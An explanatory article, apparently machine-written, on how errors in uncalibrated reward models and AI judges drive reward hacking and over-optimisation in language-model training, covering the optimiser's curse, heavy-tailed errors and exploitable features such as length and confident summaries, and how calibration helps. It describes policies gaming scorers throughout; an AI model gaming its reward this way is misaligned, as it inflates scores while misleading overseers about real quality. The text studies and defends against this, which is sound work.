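# Optimising against uncalibrated proxy scores: how errors in a score become reward hacking, and what calibration can do about it

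## Proxy scores, true reward and what calibration means

A proxy score is an easily computed number that stands in for a quality that is slow or expensive to measure. Developers of large language models use proxy scores because people cannot grade all the responses a model produces during training. A second program scores the responses, and the developers select responses or retrain the model to raise the scores. This works as long as the score follows what people want. If the score is too high for some kind of response, the model can score higher by producing more of that kind, which researchers call reward hacking. With enough optimisation, the score may keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

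A score is calibrated if its numbers match the quality they stand for. For answers that are either right or wrong, this means that about 80% of the responses a calibrated scorer rates at 0.8 should be correct (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*).

A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and a response is the text the model returns. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy is the model before optimisation, and the optimised policy is the result of selecting or training for a high score. S is the proxy score and Y is the true reward, meaning the quality that people actually want. Researchers can observe Y only through gold labels, which are expensive measurements they agree to treat as the truth. A gold label may be an expert's verdict, but in many experiments it is a stronger model's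 score. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) took a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. This makes gold labels plentiful, but the "truth" is then itself a model's output.

### How a score drives a policy

Scores usually come from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard method. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors from a team of about 40 ranked between four and nine responses, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so these labels were noisy.

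The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(S(x, y₁) − S(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

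An AI judge is a general language model instructed to grade responses, often against written criteria. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job as the automatic metrics researchers use to evaluate finished systems, although the two research communities rarely cite each other. Judges now also supply training rewards for leading models. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge and grades against a rubric, while the judge for Kimi K3 writes a rubric and ranks candidate responses through a tournament of paired comparisons. Neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated. For some tasks, an automatic check, such as an answer key or software tests, can replace the judge.

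With a score in hand, a developer can improve responses without retraining anything. In best-of-n, the developer draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the reference policy. Writing π₀ for the reference policy and π for a candidate, the objective for each prompt is to maximise

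E[S(x, y)] under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of optimisation, and a larger β gives the penalty less weight. Many papers instead use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of the β used here. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic checks.

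The objective has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting responses to individual users, derives in a few lines. At the best policy, the quantity S(x, y) − (1/β) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) must be the same for every response to the prompt. If it were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would raise the objective. Solving for π gives

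πᵦ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · S(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This is exponential tilting: each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 5, a response that scores 0.9 gains a factor of e, about 2.7, over a response that scores 0.7. Practical training algorithms only approximate this solution. Best-of-n comes close to it as well, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes, provided that the scores are bounded and some regularity conditions hold.

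### What a calibrated score is

A score S is calibrated under a policy π if, for every value s that it takes,

E[Y | S = s] = s, with responses drawn from π

A proxy score is calibrated if the responses that receive the score s have an average true reward of s. To see how to check this, suppose that a reference policy writes 1,000 responses, a judge gives each response one of five scores, and an expert then accepts it (gold label 1) or rejects it (gold label 0).

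| Proxy score | Responses | Accepted | Mean gold label | Score minus gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | +0.50 |
| All (mean 0.50) | 1,000 | 450 | 0.45 | +0.05 |

The judge is perfectly calibrated in four bins and badly overconfident in the top one, where the expert accepts only 40 of the 100 responses, fewer than in the middle bin. Researchers usually condense such a table into the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the size of the gap over the bins and weights each bin by its share of responses. Here it is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, lower than the 0.074 that Agnihotri and Kapoor measured for the better of two judges during training. The average is low because the reference policy rarely produces responses in the top bin, but optimisation moves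 probability towards that bin.

A simple way to calibrate a score is to replace it with the mean gold label of its bin, though more careful methods exist. In the top bin, this changes the score from 0.9 to 0.40. The residual of a response is its true reward minus its calibrated score, so in the top bin an accepted response has a residual of +0.60 and a rejected one has −0.40. The residuals sum to zero over the whole bin.

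Much of the literature on calibration concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, rather than the scores used to train it. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to the answer it has chosen, and it is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a bad reward harms this property. He trained an 8-billion-parameter model to agree with planted wrong answers, and its confidence error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions went from 0.097 to 0.103, a change that could be chance (p = 0.38). A model's confidence can be well calibrated when the score that trained it is not, and vice versa. The two kinds of calibration coincide only when a judge's confidence in its verdict is used as the reward, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's system. *WildReward* (2026) tests a third kind, whether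 a larger gap between the scores of two responses makes it more likely that the higher-scoring one is better.

### Calibration against correlation and ranking

A score can rank responses perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, a judge might give scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to four responses whose true rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation is 1 and every pair is in the right order, so best-of-n always picks the best response. But every score is 0.5 too high, and a developer who reads the top score as a 90% chance of success would be wrong, because that response succeeds only 40% of the time.

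The opposite failure is a judge that gives every response in the table above a score of 0.45, the average gold label. This judge is perfectly calibrated under the reference policy, with an ECE of zero, but it is nearly useless because it can't distinguish between responses, so best-of-n with it is a random draw. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor compare judges by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, which measures both calibration and how well a judge separates good responses from bad. Lower is better. On the example, the five-bin judge scores 0.242, barely better than the constant judge's 0.248, because its errors in the top bin cancel most of the gain from the other bins. Correcting the top bin lowers its score to 0.217.

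Correlation would have hidden the problem, because the judge's score across the 1,000 responses has a correlation of 0.73 with the mean gold label of its bin, even though responses with the highest score are worse on average than those with the middle one. Real evaluations run the same risk. *CogEvol* (2026), a project on generating educational web pages, used an AI judge whose reward averaged 0.54 on a sample of pages that people rated at 0.25 on the same scale. The project measured agreement with people by correlation, which ignores any constant gap. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes a similar upward shift in AI judges' scores for search results. Gehrmann points out that benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench 2, report how often a model identifies the best response but do not report calibration.

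### Why comparison-trained scores have no natural scale

Reward models trained on comparisons are uncalibrated because their training loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score under one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score under another leaves the loss unchanged. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a shift for each prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions have the same loss. The InstructGPT researchers had to choose a zero point by hand, so before reinforcement learning they shifted the reward model so that responses written by their contractors scored 0 on average.

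Treating the raw output as a probability is therefore unjustified. Agnihotri and Kapoor took a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs and mapped its score to the range from 0 to 1, which gave 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47. Both work for FuturixAI, which makes the rival judge in their comparison, but the reward model's training makes an error of this kind unsurprising. They also report that, after calibration on 100 labels, the same reward model beat FuturixAI's judge on two benchmarks of preference pairs.

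Raw scores can help compare responses across prompts, although Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody should use them this way. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts, with four human-rated responses per prompt, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The kept responses had a mean helpfulness between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on which of six reward models scored them, against 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the order within any prompt, but the responses kept using the adjusted scores were worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtracted averages evidently held information about which prompts had good responses, even in the three models trained only on pairwise preferences. Pairwise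 training doesn't guarantee this information, though, and a model that ranks responses better within prompts can have less of it. When the researchers trained small reward models with and without a term for each prompt's average rating, the version without it ordered pairs within a prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected responses rated 0.118 points lower.

How much the missing scale matters depends on how the developer uses the score. In exponential tilting, adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the optimised policy unchanged, because the constant cancels when normalising by Z(x). GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, needs no common scale because it standardises rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt (*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, 2026). With the older algorithm PPO, Wu and colleagues show that the offset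 can alter the updates. A constant error is therefore often harmless when the score is used to choose responses, but it makes the score unreliable as a measure of how good those responses are. It also distorts measurements of reward hacking, because the gap between average proxy score and average true reward, which researchers use as a warning sign, depends on the proxy's units and zero point (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). Errors that differ between responses to the same prompt do not cancel, so they change which responses the policy produces.

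### Calibration belongs to a score and a policy together

The definition above averages over responses from a particular policy, so calling a judge calibrated is incomplete without naming the policy. In the 0.7 bin above, the expert accepted 140 of 200 responses. Suppose that 100 of them were short, with 90 accepted, and 100 were long, with 50 accepted. The bin is calibrated as a whole, but it lacks conditional calibration, which requires the match to hold within groups such as short and long responses, or within each prompt. If a new policy writes only long responses, the judge still scores them 0.7, but the expert accepts only half. Length has become an exploitable feature, a property that the policy can change and that raises the score more than it raises the true reward.

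Ideal tilting on a single prompt would not cause this. It multiplies the probability of all responses with the same score by the same factor, so the mix of long and short responses in each bin doesn't change, and neither does the bin's mean gold label. The share of responses in the overconfident bin does grow. Across several prompts, even ideal tilting can shift the averages, because Z(x) differs between prompts and the mix of prompts behind a given score changes. Actual training changes a network's weights and may not preserve the mix in either case.

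Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, observed this loss of calibration directly. They calibrated an AI judge on a base policy's responses to Chatbot Arena prompts, using gold labels from GPT-5. They then ran a transport audit, in which they collected fresh gold labels for other policies' responses and tested whether the residuals still averaged zero. The calibration held for a clone of the base policy, a stronger model and a version with a different system prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful policy, the calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on average. That is an extreme case, but the prompts came from the same pool, so the change in responses was enough to break the calibration.

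Calibration can also fail when the prompts change. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was slightly underconfident when the policy trained on a broad set of mathematics problems. When they restricted training to 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

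## Why choosing the highest score also chooses its errors

A score can mislead under optimisation even if its errors follow no pattern and average zero over the reference policy's responses. Picking the highest-scoring response favours good responses, but also ones that the scorer happened to overrate. The chosen response is therefore usually worse than its score suggests, and a model with two normal variables shows by how much.

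### A score with random error

Suppose that the score of a response is its true reward plus an error:

S = V + E

V is the true reward Y minus its average under the reference policy. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among responses with the same true value, the average score equals that value, so the score is statistically unbiased.

Calibration concerns the reverse average, which is the true value of the responses that receive a given score. V and E have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so once S is known they must have the same average. The two averages add up to S, which gives

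E[V | S] = S/2

A response that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, because excellent responses are rare and most scores of 2 come from fairly good responses with an error that raised the score. If the variances differ, the same reasoning for normal variables gives E[V | S] = S · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). An unbiased score is therefore uncalibrated whenever it contains error of this kind.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winner of best-of-16 scores about 2.50 on average. Half of that, 1.25, is true value, and the other half is error.

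| n | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The last column is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n as long as no two responses tie. It grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats would take an n of around 60,000, as OpenAI points out in an explanation of best-of-n.

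The true value in the table keeps rising with n, so this model contains no over-optimisation. Random error still causes two problems. Half of the apparent gain is false, and the real gain is only 71% of what selecting by a perfect score would give. Calibration fixes the first problem. If the developer replaces S with S/2, the best-of-16 winner has an average score of 1.25, which matches its average true value. But halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the same response wins and the real gain does not improve.

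Calibration can change which response is chosen when the scorer is more reliable for some responses than for others. Suppose that true quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the error has a variance of 1 for long responses and 0.25 for short ones. A long response that scores 2.0 has an average true quality of 2.0/2 = 1.0, while a short response that scores 1.5 has an average true quality of 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. The short response is therefore chosen after calibration, even though the long one has the higher raw score.

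### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In decision analysis, an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option's value should be expected to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. A later statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), credits them with the term. Economists call the effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

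The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option with the highest true value. Then

estimate(i) − value(i) ≥ estimate(i) − value(j) ≥ estimate(j) − value(j)

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than j, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than i. When the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left-hand side averages zero or more. This is true even if the errors are not normally distributed or independent.

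The average disappointment grows with the number of options and shrinks as the differences between their true values increase. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten it is 1.54. If three options are instead worth −1, 0 and 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.54, although the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this last figure from 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation. Best-of-n is prone to the effect because a policy's responses to one prompt are often of similar quality.

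Errors do less damage when the options share them. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options. The analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overrated, in which case the analyst chooses an overrated one. If both errors always have the same sign, that chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero.

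Writers on AI usually call this effect regressional Goodhart. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) with dividing the law into four mechanisms. The regressional kind occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule.

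Smith and Winkler recommend the same remedy. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values, combines it with the estimates to get an average true value for each option, and chooses the option with the highest average. In the normal model above, this average is S/2, the calibrated score. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get the probability distributions from somewhere. For a proxy score, gold labels can supply them, but labels collected on the reference policy's responses describe only those responses.

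### Fresh error and fixed error

Whether a trained policy picks up an error depends on whether the error recurs when the scorer grades the same response again. An AI judge that samples its reasoning at random may give a response 0.6 once and 0.8 the next time. This error is fresh, meaning that it is redrawn at each scoring. A reward model's error is normally fixed, because the model returns the same number every time, so a response that it overrates stays overrated.

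Best-of-n scores each response once, so it selects for both fresh and fixed error. Suppose the error in the normal model is half fresh and half fixed, each with a variance of 0.5. The winner of best-of-16 still scores 2.50 on average, made up of 1.25 of true value, 0.625 of fixed error and 0.625 of fresh error. If the developer scores the winner again, the second score averages about 1.88, because the new fresh error averages zero. Rescoring therefore exposes the inflation from fresh error without gold labels, but it can't expose fixed error, which is the same each time. Scoring every candidate four times and selecting on the average raises the winner's true value from 1.25 to 1.39. Unlimited rescoring would raise it only to 1.44, compared with 1.77 for a perfect score.

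Reinforcement learning treats the two kinds of error differently. In its simplest form, training raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score, so the average update is

E[S̄(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

where S̄ is the score averaged over repeated scorings of the same response, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Fresh error pushes a response's probability up on one occasion and down on another, and it drops out of this average. It does make individual updates noisier, so training needs more samples to reach the same precision. Fixed error is part of S̄, and the update treats it exactly like true reward. A policy can therefore learn it, provided that the error goes with some property of responses that the policy can reproduce.

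### How a policy learns a fixed error

A small example shows this happening. Describe each response to a prompt by two features, φ₁ and φ₂, which are independent standard normal variables under the reference policy. The true reward is φ₁, and φ₂ is irrelevant to quality. The reward model has learned slightly wrong weights:

Y = φ₁

S = φ₁ + 0.5φ₂

Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βφ₁ + 0.5βφ₂). For the first feature, the normal density exp(−φ₁²/2) times exp(βφ₁) is proportional to exp(−(φ₁ − β)²/2), so φ₁ stays normal with the same variance and its mean moves from 0 to β. Likewise, the mean of φ₂ moves from 0 to 0.5β. The average score rises by β + 0.5 × 0.5β = 1.25β, while the average true reward rises by β. At β = 2, the developer measures a gain of 2.5, but the true reward has risen by only 2.

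The irrelevant feature also uses up KL divergence. For normal variables with a variance of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between the old and new means, which is 0.625β² here. A fifth of this comes from φ₂. With the same divergence, a perfect score would have raised the true reward by 1.12β. The shift in φ₂ doesn't harm the policy as long as φ₂ stays irrelevant, but it would if large values of φ₂ began to make responses worse.

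*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) generalises this by writing the learned reward as a weighted average of a true part and a spurious part. It shows that tilting then multiplies the ideal policy by an extra factor that depends on how the spurious part varies among responses of equal true quality. In the example above, φ₂ has the same distribution whatever the value of φ₁, so the factor is constant and φ₁ has the same distribution as it would under a perfect score with the same β. When the two parts are related, the factor can shift probability towards worse responses. The paper includes a case in which optimisation lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

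Real reward models rely on many features, and the calculation extends to them directly. Let φ be a list of d independent standard normal features, w the true weights and w + δ the fitted weights, so that δ is the fitting error. Tilting moves the feature means by β(w + δ). If δ is orthogonal to w, the average score rises by β(|w|² + |δ|²) and the true reward by β|w|². The real share of the gain is therefore

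|w|² / (|w|² + |δ|²)

In the two-feature example this is 1/1.25, or 80%. Orthogonality is a reasonable approximation with many features, because label noise scatters the fitted weights in all directions, so only about 1/d of the squared error lies along w.

For an ordinary linear regression with many more labels than features, |δ|² is roughly the label noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of labels. With a noise variance of 4, 1,000 features and 16,000 labels, |δ|² is about 0.25. If |w|² is 1, the real share is again 80%, and doubling the number of labels raises it to about 89%.

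Such a regression is unbiased, so before optimisation the score of every response is right on average over the random labels the developer might have collected. But once the developer fits the weights, the labelling noise becomes fixed error, and the policy moves in whatever direction δ happens to point. The false part of the gain, β|δ|², is never negative, and it appears even when w is zero and no real improvement is possible.

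### When separate data does not help

One way to check an optimised policy is to evaluate it with a second reward model trained on different labels. This works in the linear example because the second model's fitting error is independent of the first's, so its estimate of the gain is correct on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the check fails if both models share a bias. The paper considers decisions such as pricing and medical treatment, where an analyst fits a model of outcomes, chooses the policy it rates best and then uses a model to estimate the benefit. The estimate equals the true benefit plus the model's average error on the decisions the new policy makes. Separate data removes the part of that error that comes from chance, but leaves any part that would recur in every sample.

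Their simplest case has a single treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data with randomly assigned treatments. If the peak is 1 and t₀ is 0.99, the fitted line has a mean squared error of only 0.0033. But the line keeps rising, so the model picks t = 1, where it predicts an outcome of 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Every new sample gives the same line, so a second model trained on separate data makes the same prediction. Bastani and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated, which is true on average, but the model badly overrates the few treatments above 0.99, much like a judge that is overconfident only in its top bin.

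A more flexible model can also have this problem. Statisticians fit such models with regularisation, a penalty that favours small weights when data are scarce. In one example, an outcome depends on a person's characteristic x and not on whether the person goes to location A or B, but almost everyone in the data went to B. The data can't show whether x matters everywhere or only in B, so the penalty splits the effect of x evenly between the two explanations. The resulting policy sends people with a negative x to A, and the model predicts a benefit of about 0.2 times the effect of x, although there is none. New samples produce the same split. More data with enough people in A would eventually correct it.

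Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, using the published characteristics of real refugees. They made employment depend on the person and on the location but not on the match between them, so no assignment that filled every location could beat a random one. They trained three types of model on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 more, and repeated this 250 times. The gains estimated with the models were around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies of the real problem. Refitting the models on resampled data reduced the false gain for two of the three types but not for the third.

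This shows that agreement between models can prove little, not that the published gains were false. One of the original research teams has since established gains with a method that relies only on observed outcomes. The practice is common. Of the 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues examined in the journal *Management Science*, 53 used a model to evaluate the policy it had helped to choose, and 35 used the same model. In reward modelling, two models with the same architecture and the same kind of labels are likely to share biases, so both may overrate the same outputs.

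The features are another source of fixed error. The calculations above took them as given, but a neural reward model has to learn them. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a case simple enough to analyse. Each input is a long list of independent normal variables, and the true reward depends on one hidden direction, meaning one weighted sum of those variables. Training first aligns the neurons of a two-layer network with that direction, giving more weight to high-reward examples. It then freezes the neurons and fits the output weights.

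The analysis shows that a constant fraction of the neurons learn the true direction, provided that the weighting is not too strong at the start. If it is too strong, training concentrates on a few high-reward examples that may be misleading. A developer can strengthen the weighting once the neurons have learned the direction, but any remaining error in their alignment then acts like φ₂ in the score φ₁ + 0.5φ₂. That score has an alignment of 0.89 with the true direction, where 1 is perfect, because φ₂ is irrelevant.

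Higuchi and colleagues measure the reward model's error under the optimised policy rather than the reference policy, because tilting can magnify small errors where rewards are high. As β increases, the ideal policy improves, but the bound on the damage from errors also grows. For a reward with a rounded peak, doubling β multiplies the part of the bound due to imperfect features by about 3.4. The bound is much looser when an imperfect proxy, rather than the true labels, decides which examples get more weight. With features that span ten dimensions, the same part can grow by a factor of 64. These are upper limits in a theoretical model. They leave out a further term for how well the data cover the new policy, and Higuchi and colleagues did not test them on a language model.

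### Why the tails of the error matter

In the normal model, harder selection always finds more true value. This result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a level falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as the level rises, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal errors are light-tailed, and power-law errors are heavy-tailed.

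Suppose a response scores 10, the sum of its true value V and the score's error E, and both have normal densities proportional to exp(−x²/2). An even split of 5 and 5 then has a density proportional to exp(−25), compared with exp(−50) for a split of 10 and 0. The even split is far more likely, so a high score is good evidence of a good response. If the densities are instead proportional to exp(−√x) for positive x, the even split gives exp(−4.5) and the uneven one gives exp(−3.2), so the score is more likely to come from one extreme value. If only the error has a heavy tail, that extreme value is almost always the error.

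Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for independent V and E. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of responses that score above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, that average returns to the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although under independence optimisation can't push the average true value below its starting point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that, when the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

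A KL penalty does not prevent this, because very rare responses with extreme errors can raise a policy's average score a lot while adding little divergence. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 0.5% of its responses, and otherwise matches the reference policy, raises its average score by about 7.5 with a KL divergence of 0.07 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million in five responses per million, it gains the same 7.5 with a divergence of 0.00014 nats. If the error were normal with variance 1, the same gain from error alone would require at least 28 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under such a policy stays close to its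 average under the reference policy.

This proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They also note that the problem can't arise when the score is bounded, as with a judge that scores from 0 to 1. Clipping an unbounded score is riskier when the true reward is also heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with clipped profits would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

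Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that harder selection finds better responses either. That conclusion also assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with a true value between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The score is unbiased and the error is light-tailed, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As selection gets harder, the true value of the selected responses therefore approaches a limit instead of continuing to grow. The paper gives this limit as 0, though a direct calculation gives 1.

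*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence between the true value and the error more systematically. When the two are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value of responses scoring above a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, as in the two-feature example, this is 0.8m if they are independent, 0.94m if the covariance is −0.2, and 0.73m if it is +0.2. The paper assumes that a is greater than b. Without that assumption, higher-scoring responses can be worse on average even though every variable is normal. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25m.

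They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to go with low true values. In this case, the true value falls to its minimum as selection gets stronger, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The error's tail alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

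Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched directly for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02, whereas a heavy tail would allow extreme gains with little divergence.

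The tests covered two models and measured the score rather than its error, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimisation should not eventually lower the true reward, but it has done so in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because responses that score too high may have features that people dislike.

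Later work has not settled how common heavy tails are. In 2025 Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed measuring proxy tails in real applications as future work. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* tested the effects of artificial heavy tails, created by transforming reward scores, adding noise or attacking the reward model with chosen tokens. In theory, a developer using best-of-n would see much larger errors under heavy tails. If the chance of an error above t falls as exp(−√t), the largest of 16 errors averages about 13 and the largest of 1,000 averages about 58. For standard normal errors, the averages are 1.8 and 3.2.

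## Which errors a trained policy learns to exploit

The errors that do the most harm in training tend to correlate with a recognisable feature of the response, such as its length or tone. Every reward model makes many such errors, but training amplifies only some of them.

### What makes a feature exploitable

A policy is likely to exploit a feature when the feature raises the score more than it raises the true reward, the policy can change the feature, responses with the feature appear during training, and using it raises the score more than doing the task better would.

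Suppose the judge in the worked example gives its top score of 0.9 to responses that end with a confident summary. Adding one raises an ordinary response's score from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers its chance of acceptance from 50% to 40%. Better content would raise the score only to 0.7 but would increase the chance of acceptance to 70%. Under exponential tilting with β = 5, the summary multiplies a response's probability by e², about 7.4, and the better content multiplies it by e, about 2.7. A tenth of the reference policy's responses already end with such a summary, so the policy samples them often.

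An error does less harm if the policy can't exploit it or rarely encounters it. A judge that overrates every response to one prompt by the same amount gives the policy nothing to exploit, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. Rare errors are also hard to learn, because reinforcement learning strengthens only responses that the policy samples. For example, Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring token sequence for Starling, but a policy almost never writes it.

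Consider the current policy's responses to one prompt. As tilting increases β, the average of any feature φ over these responses changes at the rate Cov(φ, S), and the average true reward changes at the rate Cov(Y, S), with both covariances taken over the same responses. A feature's average can therefore rise even if the scorer ignores the feature, as long as it tends to occur with something the scorer rewards.

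Whether optimisation favours exploiting an error depends on how hard it is to raise the score by other means. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score compresses many qualities into one number, which best preserves easily measured qualities such as length and deference. Increasing these is easier than reasoning better, so optimisation favours them.

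### Features that real scorers overrate

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models for several such features. Four were recent models that scored near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and the fifth was an older model built on the DeBERTa network.

**Length.** People who compare responses tend to choose the longer one, partly because it often contains more information and partly because length looks like thoroughness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how strong this tendency is. In one study, an AI annotator that favoured the longer response matched 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena.

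Fein and colleagues measured length bias in reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. The older model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but often preferred the correct answer once it was padded. Several of the newer models made the opposite error and rated short wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

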